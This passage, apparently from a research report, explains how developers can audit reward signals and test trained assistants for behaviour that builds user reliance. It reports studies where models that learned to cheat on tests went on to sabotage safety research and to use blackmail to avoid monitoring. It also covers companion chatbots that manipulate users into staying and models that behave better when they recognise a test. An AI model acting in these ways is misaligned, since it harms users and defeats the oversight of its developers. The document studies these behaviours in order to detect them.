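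The wording of the instruction matters a lot. In the maths conversations where the user was always right, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" greatly reduced later agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction work much less well. Instructions to praise the user made the model praise people less afterwards, but mostly didn't stop it agreeing with their mistakes. Instructions that were better at producing the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. This pattern did not hold in the fifth case, where the model had not yet learned to follow instructions.

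These models all learned by imitation, but MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that inoculation also works in reinforcement learning. In their experiments, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. Inoculated models, which were trained with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, still cheated but didn't develop these other behaviors.

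Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated this with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and trained the model five times under each condition. They measured misbehaviour in conversations with an automated auditor and in two staged office scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to prevent the company from monitoring it and one where it could frame a colleague. Training on the flawed tests raised the combined misbehaviour score. When the prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

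The researchers also tried to give the model this view of cheating in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests, then ran the same reinforcement learning without the special prompt. The model spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning, but its misbehaviour scores after reinforcement learning ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received neither the documents nor the prompt. Some of the increase came from the documents, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the difference remained when the researchers left that scenario out.

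This result should make auditors cautious about asking a model for its views. An assistant might consistently say that it wants people to become independent while training on user ratings continues to push its behaviour towards encouraging reliance.

Inoculation is less dependable than these experiments might suggest. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha's team found no measurable benefit from it in their own models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 still misbehaved under some system prompts, including harmless ones. Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to cheat without becoming malicious in other ways, so there was almost nothing for inoculation to prevent. Partway through training, the researchers added prompts that condemned cheating, expecting that a model that cheated anyway might come to see itself as bad. Cheating fell for a while and then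 recovered, and the models' other behaviour hardly changed. The same kind of reward can therefore have very different side effects depending on the model, the tasks and the prompts, and researchers can't yet predict those effects well.

None of these studies involved users who came to rely on an assistant. If inoculation worked for reliance as it did in reinforcement learning, the assistant would still write ready-made messages whenever that earned reward. At best, learning to do this might not lead to worse behavior, such as discouraging users from asking their friends for advice. That would be useful, but it wouldn't help the user who wanted to learn.

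### From an incentive to a finding

An auditor who finds that an objective rewards reliance still doesn't know what the model has learned, so a fair report would name the behaviour the objective favours and the test that would detect it.

A clean test result doesn't rule out a problem with the objective either. In Khalifa's experiment, a quarter of the models found the loophole in the first round. If that were the true rate, a developer who trained one model would have a 75% chance of missing the problem, and would need to train 11 models for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The result also no longer applies once the developer changes the base model or the fine-tuning data, because either change can supply the ability or the examples that the earlier model lacked.

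A developer could get more information from one experiment by planting the behaviour in a test model they don't intend to release. They would add a small share of conversations in which the assistant writes the message and skips the lesson, then train the model in the usual way. They would train a second copy the same way but without user signals in the reward, since the habit might grow for other reasons. If the habit spread only in the first copy, the developer would know that user signals reward it and that a model can learn it in their training, even if no model they had trained so far had shown it.

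## Auditing the reward signal before training

Planting a behaviour in a test model and watching whether it spreads takes two training runs, but a developer can learn much of what the reward favours before either run, because the preference data and the reward model already exist. The auditor first lists the user signals that go into the reward, then compares the replies people chose with those they rejected. The auditor then uses the reward model to score pairs of replies that differ in one respect, and picks the highest-scoring of many samples to see which habits become more common.

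### Listing the signals

For each user signal, the auditor records where it enters training and how long after a reply the developer observes it. For Meta's AI characters, the account by Nie and colleagues supplies most of the entries:

| Signal | Where it enters | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' choice of the more engaging reply | Main reward | One reply |
| Predicted thumbs-up | Ranking of replies for the model to imitate | One reply |
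| Predicted continuation | Ranking of replies for the model to imitate | Ten minutes |
| Length of the conversation so far | Choice of training prompts | Whole conversation |
| Engagement breadth and depth | Choice between versions and between training recipes | Seven days |

The entry for conversation length is easy to overlook. Meta's team balanced short and long conversations among its training prompts, partly for "power user retention". The goal of keeping heavy users therefore influenced the data, although it does not appear in any reward term.

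Prompt selection can also have unintended effects. When Nie and colleagues selected prompts on which the model's replies scored poorly, they overrepresented romantic and other role-play conversations by a factor of four, because the reward model gave lower scores to long conversations in general. They switched to prompts on which scores varied most between replies.

The time horizons differ a lot within one process. During reinforcement learning, the team kept the earlier part of each conversation fixed and optimised only the final reply, so nothing the user did afterwards affected the reward. An auditor who stopped there would record a horizon of one reply and miss the seven-day test. The list should also include any number tuned against user behaviour, such as a reward weight or a preferred reply length.

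### Whether approval already rewards reliance

Even when the list contains only ratings and no count of return visits, those ratings can favour the same replies that bring people back. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict, such as a dispute over household chores, in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They read either a GPT-4o reply that took the narrator's side or a rewrite in the same style that agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

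In both experiments, people rated the quality of the agreeing replies 9% higher, trusted the assistant more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. But they were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, 28% less in the imagined conflicts and 10% less in the real ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an extended version in *Science* under the same title, with a further experiment on 801 people. Telling participants that a human had written the reply didn't significantly change its effect on their judgement.

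A developer who trained on ratings from such conversations would therefore reward replies that also make people want to return, even if the objective didn't include return visits.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the disagreeing assistant told people that they were in the wrong. No group got a reply that helped them think through the conflict without taking sides, and people might have liked that nearly as much as flattery. The experiments also measured what people said they would do after a single session, not whether they formed a habit. In the imagined conflicts, agreement raised people's intention to return by less when the reply was also written like a message from a close friend, so an auditor who tests each feature separately may mispredict their combined effect.

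Ratings from real use support this. In more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found an above-average share of thumbs-up when users handed over decisions, and also when conversations could lead users to false beliefs or moral judgements that weren't their own. The pattern was consistent across subjects. The share was above average even where users had visibly come to believe something false, probably because people can't mark down a harm they haven't noticed.

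These data come only from people who chose to rate, and the main comparison doesn't include the study's separate measure of reliance. Sharma and colleagues also don't count a lost skill as disempowering unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. By this standard, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered. The closest equivalent to harmful dependence in the study is having the AI write one's personal messages, and the ratings of those conversations are a good reason for a developer to check the reward.

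### Comparing chosen and rejected replies

The simplest check of preference data is to define a feature, find the pairs in which only one reply has it, and count how often people chose that reply. Nie and colleagues make this kind of comparison for length, formatting, emojis and stock phrases such as "I feel like". They also compare the replies their filter accepted as training examples with those it rejected, and track the same features in the model's output after each training stage.

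They don't report doing this for reliance, but the method would work for features such as these:

- The reply offers to do the task again, for example by asking the user to paste in the next message from their date.
- The reply discourages other help, for example by suggesting that friends wouldn't understand.
- The reply gives a finished result without explaining how to produce one.
- The reply answers without finding out whether the user wants to learn.

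Sharma and colleagues examined 3,850 real conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance. Some users dismissed therapy or family as inadequate, said only the assistant understood them, or worried about reaching their message limit. An auditor could collect remarks like these and check whether people prefer replies that agree with them.

Suppose that in each of 2,000 pairs, only one of the two replies offers to write the next message, and people chose that reply 1,160 times, or 58%. Chance alone would hardly ever produce such a lead. The offer might still not be why people chose those replies, since they may also be longer or more complete. Meta's team reduces this problem by discarding pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis. An auditor can also control for length in a regression.

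Noisy labels make preferences look weaker than they are. In one of Meta's experiments, three raters judged each pair, and the resulting reward models predicted about 60% of single judgements but 71–73% of the choices on which all three agreed. A 58% share in data with one rater per pair may therefore understate the raters' shared preference.

The count is also uninformative if the replies in each pair don't differ in the feature being counted. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those that people express in it. If both replies in every pair write the user's message in full, the data can't show whether people would have preferred a lesson. The reward model will still score a lesson based on whatever it has learned about length or tone, and nobody will have checked whether that score makes sense. An auditor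 should therefore report how many pairs differ in a feature and which replies won.

### Finding features that nobody listed

Movva and colleagues also offer a way to find features without naming them in advance. They convert each reply in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network (a sparse autoencoder) breaks these differences into 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the replies differ. The researchers then check the description against 300 other pairs and estimate how each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant.

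They applied the method to seven public datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Several of the results bear on reliance:

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps rather than a change of mindset | +17 |
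| Community Alignment | Says that the answer depends on the person | +1 |
| Reddit | Offers encouragement or anecdotes instead of practical guidance | +10 |

The preference for direct advice resembles the bias against clarifying questions that Nie and colleagues found in thumbs-up data. But the datasets often conflict. For example, Reddit users favoured replies that took a critical stance, while raters in Community Alignment marked them down. Since developers often mix datasets, an auditor should analyse the mixture itself.

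The auditor also has to read examples before interpreting a result. In Community Alignment, replies that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise it where it is relevant. Similarly, raters might have disliked clarifying questions because many were pointless, and the reward model might then penalise the useful ones too.

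The features explain about two-thirds of a conventional reward model's advantage over guessing, so much of what people reward remains unexplained. The main results include no feature for replies that discourage other help or offer to take over next time. The replies in these datasets may rarely differ in these ways, or 32 features may be too few to capture the difference.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) uses language models to compress preference data into a short list of readable principles, which an auditor might check for unwanted biases, and then tests the principles with AI annotators. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*, including some unsafe ones that it missed. A developer could use both methods, since plain-language principles are easier to discuss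 with the people who write the rater guidelines.

Once an auditor has found an unwanted preference, the developer can sometimes correct the data. On LMArena, a site where people vote between two replies, voters tended to favour unsafe answers over refusals. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities hardly changed.

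Swapping labels would be riskier for reliance than for weapon recipes, because a weapon recipe is a bad answer for almost anyone, but a ready-made message suits plenty of users. If the developer swapped the labels on every pair in which the ready-made message had won, the reward model might learn to favour lessons even for people in a hurry. It would make more sense to swap only the pairs in which the user had asked to learn.

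### Scoring matched pairs

Patterns in the data suggest what the reward model may have learned, and the auditor can check by testing the model directly. A language model rewrites a reply to change one feature, such as adding an offer to write the next message. The reward model scores both versions, and the average difference over many pairs is the reward gap, Δ. If training uses several rewards, the auditor measures the gap in their weighted total. Both versions must answer the same prompt because scores from different conversations aren't comparable. Meta found this when its low-scoring prompts turned out to be mostly long ones.

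Rewriting a reply to change one feature usually changes others too. Adding an offer, for example, makes the reply longer, so the auditor also needs control pairs in which the second version gains a harmless sentence of the same length. Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and friendliness separately in their imagined conflicts, which gave them four versions of each reply. An auditor could do the same with any two features that might interact.

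The auditor can also vary what the user wants. They can score two replies, a ready-made message and a lesson in writing one, after the user says they are in a rush, and again after the user says they want to get better at writing them. Many people would accept a reward that favours the ready-made message when the user is in a rush. If it wins by the same margin when the user wants to improve, the reward doesn't account for what the user asked for.

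### From a reward gap to a habit

In the usual kind of reward model, a gap of 0.4 means that people would choose the reply with the feature about 60% of the time. Even with an advantage this small, reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common.

Suppose a share $p_0$ of the original model's replies show the behaviour, and each of them scores Δ higher than a reply without it. Training looks for the new share $p$ that earns the most reward, minus the usual penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the original model. It therefore maximises

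$$p\Delta-\lambda\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when $p=p_0$ and rises more and more steeply as $p$ moves away. Increasing $p$ pays until the extra penalty equals the extra reward, which gives the same multiplier as in the earlier example of cheating on programming tasks:

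$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\Delta/\lambda}$$

With Δ = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, the multiplier is $e^4$, or about 55. A behaviour found in 2% of replies starts with odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02. Multiplying by 55 gives odds of 1.11, so the behaviour ends up in about 53% of replies. Other gaps give very different results with the same penalty:

| Reward gap, Δ | How often people would choose the reply | Share of replies after training, starting from 2% |
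|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 98% |

Because the gap is in the exponent, the auditor has to measure it precisely. Suppose the score differences within matched pairs have a standard deviation of 1. With 400 pairs, the auditor would know the gap only to within about 0.1, so a measured gap of 0.4 would be compatible with 29% to 75% of replies. With 10,000 pairs, the range would narrow to 48–58%. Scoring that many pairs takes little compute compared with a training run.

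Real training may stop well short of the optimum, for instance because the run is short or the model rarely produces the behaviour. It can also go past the optimum. Nie and colleagues penalise departures from a running average of the initial model and later checkpoints, rather than from one fixed model. As a behaviour becomes more common, it also becomes more common in the reference, so the penalty restrains it less. If a second round of training started from 53% with the same gap and penalty, the optimum would be 98%.

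The calculation also assumes that every reply with the behaviour gains the same amount. An auditor should use it to decide which gaps need attention, and test the trained model to find the exact percentage.

### Picking the best of many replies

Matched pairs depend on artificial rewrites. To test the reward on the model's own replies, the auditor can generate *n* replies to each prompt, pick the highest-scoring one, and check which features are more common among these winners than among the other replies. The winners and losers also form new preference pairs, so the auditor can run Movva and colleagues' method on them and may find features nobody had thought to list.

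Sharma and colleagues used this approach to test a preference model and found that it barely changed how often Claude took over a user's judgement or decisions. They had one model write 3,600 conversations that ended by inviting the assistant to take over. They then told a smaller model to accept such invitations and kept the 360 conversations in which it did so most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each.

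They also ran the test with two artificial preference models, one that always picked a reply that took over and one that always avoided such replies. This control is useful because if the 32 replies to each prompt had all been alike, no preference model could have changed the result, and the real one would have looked harmless even if it favored replies that took over.

Still, choosing the best of 32 replies optimises much less strongly than reinforcement learning, so it can miss a rare behaviour. Suppose that scores vary between replies with a standard deviation of 1 and that the behaviour adds 0.4. Choosing the best of 32 then raises the behaviour's share from 2% to only about 4%, although the same gap could raise it to 53% in the earlier calculation. If half of the replies already showed the behaviour, its share would rise to about 70%, which is much easier to notice. Finding no increase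 is therefore fairly good evidence that the reward doesn't favour a common behaviour, but poor evidence about rare ones, for which matched pairs are more sensitive.

Errors in labeling the replies can also distort the result. Sharma and colleagues' automatic grader sometimes labeled two replies with identical advice differently because one included a phrase such as "but you know best". If a developer used that grader's labels in the reward, the assistant might learn to write every message for the user and add the phrase at the end.

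### What these checks can miss

These checks can all miss a feature if nobody listed it and readers can't see it in a single reply. For example, a message to the user's date might get a warm answer today but create a misunderstanding that takes three more messages to clear up. The message would look good to raters and to a language model asked to describe how it differed from the alternative.

Audit results also go out of date. A reward model that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of raters' choices in that month's batch of existing conversations, but only 56–58% in the next three batches. A developer who retrains the reward model on new data therefore has to repeat the audit.

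Effects that build up over many conversations are the hardest to detect. Meta's reward model, like the judge models that read one conversation at a time, receives only the character's instructions and the current conversation, so it can't account for a user's requests in earlier chats. Within one long chat, an auditor could at least add earlier requests to the history and check whether a lesson then scores higher.

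## Testing the trained model for behaviour that builds reliance

An audit of the reward can predict that training will make an assistant teach less. That prediction may be wrong, because models don't learn everything their rewards favour, so someone has to test the trained model. Testing one model can show how often it writes a message for a user to send to a date without offering to explain it. To find out what caused the habit, the developer also has to compare models.

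### Training with and without the signal

The strongest comparison is an ablation, in which the developer trains two models that differ only in whether their training rewards include the suspect signal, such as predicted thumbs-up. Both start from the same saved model and get the same prompts, the same other rewards and the same amount of training. The developer then tests both on the same conversations. If the model trained with the signal writes ready-made messages for 40% of users who wanted to learn, and the other does so for 25%, the signal probably accounts for the 15-point difference.

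Han and colleagues did something close to this when they compared three weights on predicted hearts for the Meta assistant that said "bye" too often. Using several weights helps because a habit that grows with the weight is harder to attribute to chance. The same three models could also have been tested for behaviour that builds reliance.

Setting a reward's weight to zero doesn't remove its signal if that signal also enters training elsewhere. If the developer used predicted thumbs-up to pick examples for imitation, both models have already learned from it, and the comparison will understate its effect. The model trained without the reward may also flatter less only because training changed it less overall. The developer can check this by comparing saved versions of the two models that have moved equally far from the starting model.

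Two runs with identical settings also differ by chance. Suppose the rate of ready-made messages varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The gap between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points even if the signal has no effect, so a five-point gap is weak evidence of one. With five runs of each kind, the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, and a five-point gap would be fairly convincing.

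Ten full training runs of a large model are expensive. The developer can save money by repeating only the last stage of training or by using a smaller model, but a smaller model may not learn a habit that a larger one would.

When the suspect signal is the choice between versions, the comparison needs no extra training. A company that tests five candidates and releases the most engaging one can run the same reliance tests on all five, then compare the released version's result with the average, which is what it could expect from choosing at random. One release provides little evidence, though. If engagement and the tendency to encourage reliance have a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the company would need results from around 200 candidates to detect the correlation reliably.

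### Comparing saved versions

A method that takes fewer resources is to test the versions that a developer saves during a single training run, as Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues did for sycophancy. If ready-made messages are already as common before any user signal is introduced as they are at the end, the signal didn't create the habit, although it may have stopped later training from removing it. If they become much more common just after thumbs-up data is introduced, the signal is the most likely cause, but anything else that changed at the same point could also be responsible. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update combined several changes, so comparing the model before and after it can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

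Comparing released versions is even less informative. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on requests from simulated users, including 500 in which the user proposed a close personal or professional relationship. A model scored well if it declined and mentioned its limits and the danger of emotional dependence. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored 89–94%, but its Claude 4 models scored 12–24%.

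Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have incentives to stop building models that refuse such relationships. The scores fit that explanation, but Anthropic changed many other things between the two generations and may have decided that the earlier refusals were too cold. Only Anthropic could repeat the training with one signal removed to test this. Outsiders can still point to the large drop in scores and ask what changed.

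### What existing tests score

The learning tests by Sturgeon and colleagues are the most similar to the case of the dating messages. A simulated user, usually a student, asks for help working something out without being told the answer. Each reply starts with ten points and loses seven if it gives the answer. The average score was 33.5%. Claude 4.1 Opus did best with 62.0%, and GPT-5 scored 42.9%. A typical reply explained the method at length and then stated the answer. These users had explicitly asked for guidance, so the low scores can't be excused by assuming they wanted quick answers. But the tests give little evidence of how a model treats someone who wants to learn but doesn't say so.

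Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used newer models and longer conversations in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They ran ten frontier models through 48,540 simulated six-turn chats with teenage and adult users, and scored them on 809 criteria. One harmful behaviour on their list is completing a student's task without any instruction. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%.

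The second figure comes from tests in which the researchers instructed simulated users to try to make the model fail, so it isn't a rate of harm in ordinary use. For example, a simulated learner who can't choose between two courses might keep pressing for a direct recommendation and mention an approaching deadline. The figure also averages over many harms unrelated to reliance, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy.

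Other tests concern emotional attachment. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a "user retention" score for 14 models, which averaged 77% and ranged from 41% to 97%. Despite its name, the score counts attempts to seem like a friend rather than return visits. The models date from 2024 or earlier. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts that reflect how Reddit users describe their relationships with chatbots. All four models tested encouraged companionship more often than they set limits.

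In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) applied the same measures over many turns to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All eight scored higher on behaviour that keeps a user talking than human supporters did in an existing collection of support conversations.

The scoring rules sometimes conflict. Kaffee and colleagues count follow-up questions as a retention strategy if they prolong a chat beyond what the user needed, while Sturgeon and colleagues award points for clarifying questions. An assistant that asks "What do you want her to know?" before helping with a message might gain points on one test and lose them on the other, so an auditor has to read the criteria before using a score.

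*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) explains why emotional reliance is particularly hard to score. With factual help, a person relies too much when they accept a wrong answer. Emotional support has no equivalent sign of overreliance, and setting a limit would mean deciding how much support from an AI is too much. Sharma and colleagues avoided setting one by telling their classifier not to count certain things as dependence, such as affectionate names for the assistant, technical conversations of more than 100 messages, and a preference for AI when the user still has other help that works. Without exclusions like these, a test would penalise an assistant for having satisfied users.

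### Goodbyes on companion apps

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested a moment when the company's interest in engagement conflicts openly with what the user wants. GPT-4o played a user of six popular companion apps. After four exchanges, it sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for emotional manipulation:

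| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish. With all six apps, it is 31%.

Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, had no paid extras at the time, which fits the idea that commercial incentives produce the behaviour. But it is only one app, and the audit can't show that training on engagement caused the behaviour in the other apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with popular characters, so any clinginess may come from a character's written description.

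To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. The table shows what they did next, beside each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the app audit:

| Reply to the goodbye | Share in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent |
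|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 41.7 | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm, in role-play | 13% | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 16% | 97.8 | 3.60 |

Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The hint kept them talking by making them curious, while anger led people to send more messages after all five tactics. In a sample of the people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and an engagement metric would count those messages as a success.

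The researchers told participants to say goodbye, so people with a real reason to leave might be harder to delay. Staying an extra minute also doesn't show that someone has formed a habit. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. An objective based on minutes of use could therefore favour these replies even if one based on return visits would penalise them.

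### Trying and succeeding

The goodbye studies measure how often chatbots try to keep people from leaving and how well those attempts work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, calls the first a model's propensity and the second its efficacy. In the paper's nine studies, with 10,101 people, some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for a position on public policy, an investment or a food supplement.

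When told to use manipulative tactics, the model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies about policy, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. People who discussed policy with the more manipulative version were not significantly more likely to change their minds or act on its advice. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, but this doesn't show that they caused it.

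Counting attempts can therefore give the wrong priorities. Multiplying each goodbye tactic's share by the extra time it produced suggests that hinting at one more thing would account for about 31% of all the extra time. "You're leaving already?" would account for 22%, although it was more than twice as common. This estimate is rough because it combines replies from commercial apps with effects from a laboratory chatbot.

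Counting manipulative tactics could completely miss behaviour that builds reliance. An assistant that politely writes every message for a user applies no pressure and tells no lies, but the user may never learn to write one. To measure propensity, an auditor needs to check how often the assistant leaves out a lesson the user would have wanted. Measuring efficacy requires following users over weeks or months.

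### Finding harm to a few users

Average rates can also hide the people who most need protection. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, as in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, and half of their conversations go wrong. If they use the assistant as much as everyone else, 1% of all conversations go wrong. The chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains none of these is

$$0.99^n$$

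If a model shows a reliance-building behaviour in 1% of conversations, an auditor who samples 100 conversations has a 37% chance of seeing no instances of it. The auditor needs about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with a 1% rate from one with a 0.5% rate, the auditor would need about 4,700 conversations from each.

The result also depends on whether the auditor samples conversations or users. If vulnerable users talk to the assistant five times as often as others, they account for about 9% of conversations, and a random sample of 100 conversations would almost certainly include a bad one. An auditor who instead picked 100 users at random and read one conversation from each would be less likely to find one.

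If the auditor can identify vulnerable users, five of their conversations give a 97% chance of seeing the problem. But this requires knowing which users the model treats differently. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to choose its targets based on whether a background note mentioned liking red or blue, a detail an auditor would be unlikely to check. One way to search for such groups is to attach the same request to many user profiles, change one detail at a time, and look for details that change the reply.

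### Errors by judge models

Nobody can read thousands of conversations for every version of an assistant, so most of these tests use another language model as a judge. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that most of the experts reviewing a conversation agreed with their judge in 83.3% of cases. That rate is respectable for a behaviour that occurs about half the time, but far too low for a rare one. If the experts were right and the judge mislabels one in six of both harmful and harmless conversations, then in a set of 300 with three harmful ones, it would flag about 52, of which only two or three would be harmful. A person would have to read all 52 and might still miss a harmful conversation that the judge had passed.

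Judge errors distort comparisons between models less, as long as the judge makes the same errors on both. At that error rate, the 15-point gap between the two models in the ablation would appear as ten points. But an error that depends on style can create a false difference in reliance, for example if training on ratings makes one model warmer and the judge misclassifies warmth as an attempt to create attachment.

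Judges may also favour models from the same family. When Kran and colleagues had three models label replies, the Gemini judge found less bias towards the developer's own brand in Gemini models' replies than the other two judges did. Using judges from several companies makes this kind of bias easier to notice.

Human labels are an imperfect check on a judge model. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people score some of the replies, and their judge model agreed with the average human score better than individual people did (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). But people and judges can miss the same things. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral replies. The participants often overlooked flattery and politeness, and a few preferred replies they knew to be manipulative. An auditor can test a judge more directly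 by planting the behaviour in some replies and leaving it out of otherwise identical ones.

### Simulating users who return

Most of these tests use a single message or a single conversation, but reliance develops over many visits. Kwok and colleagues show that even within one conversation, what a user said earlier can change how a model answers the same kind of message later. They led simulated users from small talk to emotional disclosures and back, and compared the replies with those given to simulated users who only made small talk. After the disclosures, 38 measures of the models' behaviour differed. Four turns of small talk later, 30 still differed, although the typical difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size. When one user who had mentioned panic attacks later said they needed to find a project rubric, GPT-5.6 Sol advised them on what to do if the search set off another attack.

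A developer could adapt this method to repeated visits by giving the assistant the same request after different histories. In one history the user has asked for 20 ready-made messages, in another they have had 20 lessons, and in a third they are new. A good assistant might notice the repeated requests for ready-made messages and ask whether the user would like to learn. An assistant that had learned to exploit reliance might offer lessons only to users who seemed likely to leave. The histories should contain the assistant's own replies, since models tend to copy the style of earlier turns.

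Simulated users whose skills change with each reply can also show how the assistant responds to someone who is becoming dependent, but not how quickly real people would become dependent, because the developer has to set that rate in the simulation. *From Reliance to Overreliance* applies its categories to real users' chat histories over several sessions, which can help check whether simulated histories are realistic.

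### Tests that a model can recognise

A capable model may be able to tell a test from a real conversation and behave better in the test. It can do this without scheming if training on similar tests taught it to behave well only on prompts that look like them. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against optimising for their scores.

Artificial conversations can also make a model look worse than it is. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in simulated dialogues than in real ones, probably because simulated participants behave differently from people. An auditor should therefore compare test results with real use. With users' permission, a developer could cut real conversations off just before an assistant reply and have the new model write that reply. If the model skips the lesson in 5% of test conversations but 20% of real ones, the test is too easy for the model to recognise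 or too unlike real requests.

An ablation gives some protection against the effects of test recognition, because both models will probably recognise the test about equally well. But if both behave perfectly whenever they recognise it, the comparison will show no difference, even if they behave very differently with real users.

### Searching for a hidden goal

Auditors can also look for a goal that a model conceals. They might question the model, stage situations in which the goal would affect its choices, search its training data or examine its internal activity. These methods could help check whether an assistant has a hidden goal of making people depend on it.

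Training on user signals can lead an assistant to build reliance without giving it a goal of doing so. For example, an assistant may write every message for its users because similar replies earned a thumbs-up in training. Auditors who search this assistant for a hidden goal will correctly find none, even if its users are losing the ability to write for themselves, so the search doesn't show whether the assistant builds reliance. Behavioural tests work with or without such a goal, because they record what the assistant does when a user who wants to learn asks for help with the next message.

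## Measuring what the model does to its users over time

A test can show that an assistant doesn't teach someone who wants to learn and asks for help with a message, but not whether that person is still unable to write one three months later. To find that out, a developer has to follow people over time and at some point see how well they write without the assistant.

### What transcripts and short tests leave out

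If a user asks a chatbot 50 times to write messages to people he is dating, the logs don't show whether he could have written them himself. If he then stops using it, he may have learned to manage alone, found a partner or switched to another chatbot.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs of loneliness, dependence and similar states. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely showed such signs, and over time the signs mostly became rarer or stayed level. In a small group the signs became more common, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something in the users' lives, such as a painful break-up, was responsible.

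An A/B test solves that problem because random assignment spreads people going through break-ups evenly between the groups. But a count of visits still doesn't show whether people return because they benefit or out of habit, and Meta's seven-day tests were too short for most people to lose a skill.

### Designs that separate value from habit

One remedy is a holdout group, in which the company keeps, say, a random 1% of users on an old version for a year while everyone else gets each update. Comparing the two groups measures the combined effect of all the updates, including effects too slow or too small for any single test to detect. In Meta's case, a group kept on version 7 would have shown whether the gains from the next eight versions added up. The company has to keep surveying people who quit, since they may have been harmed or may no longer have needed help. A holdout also compares only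 versions of the assistant, so it can't show how people would have done without an assistant.

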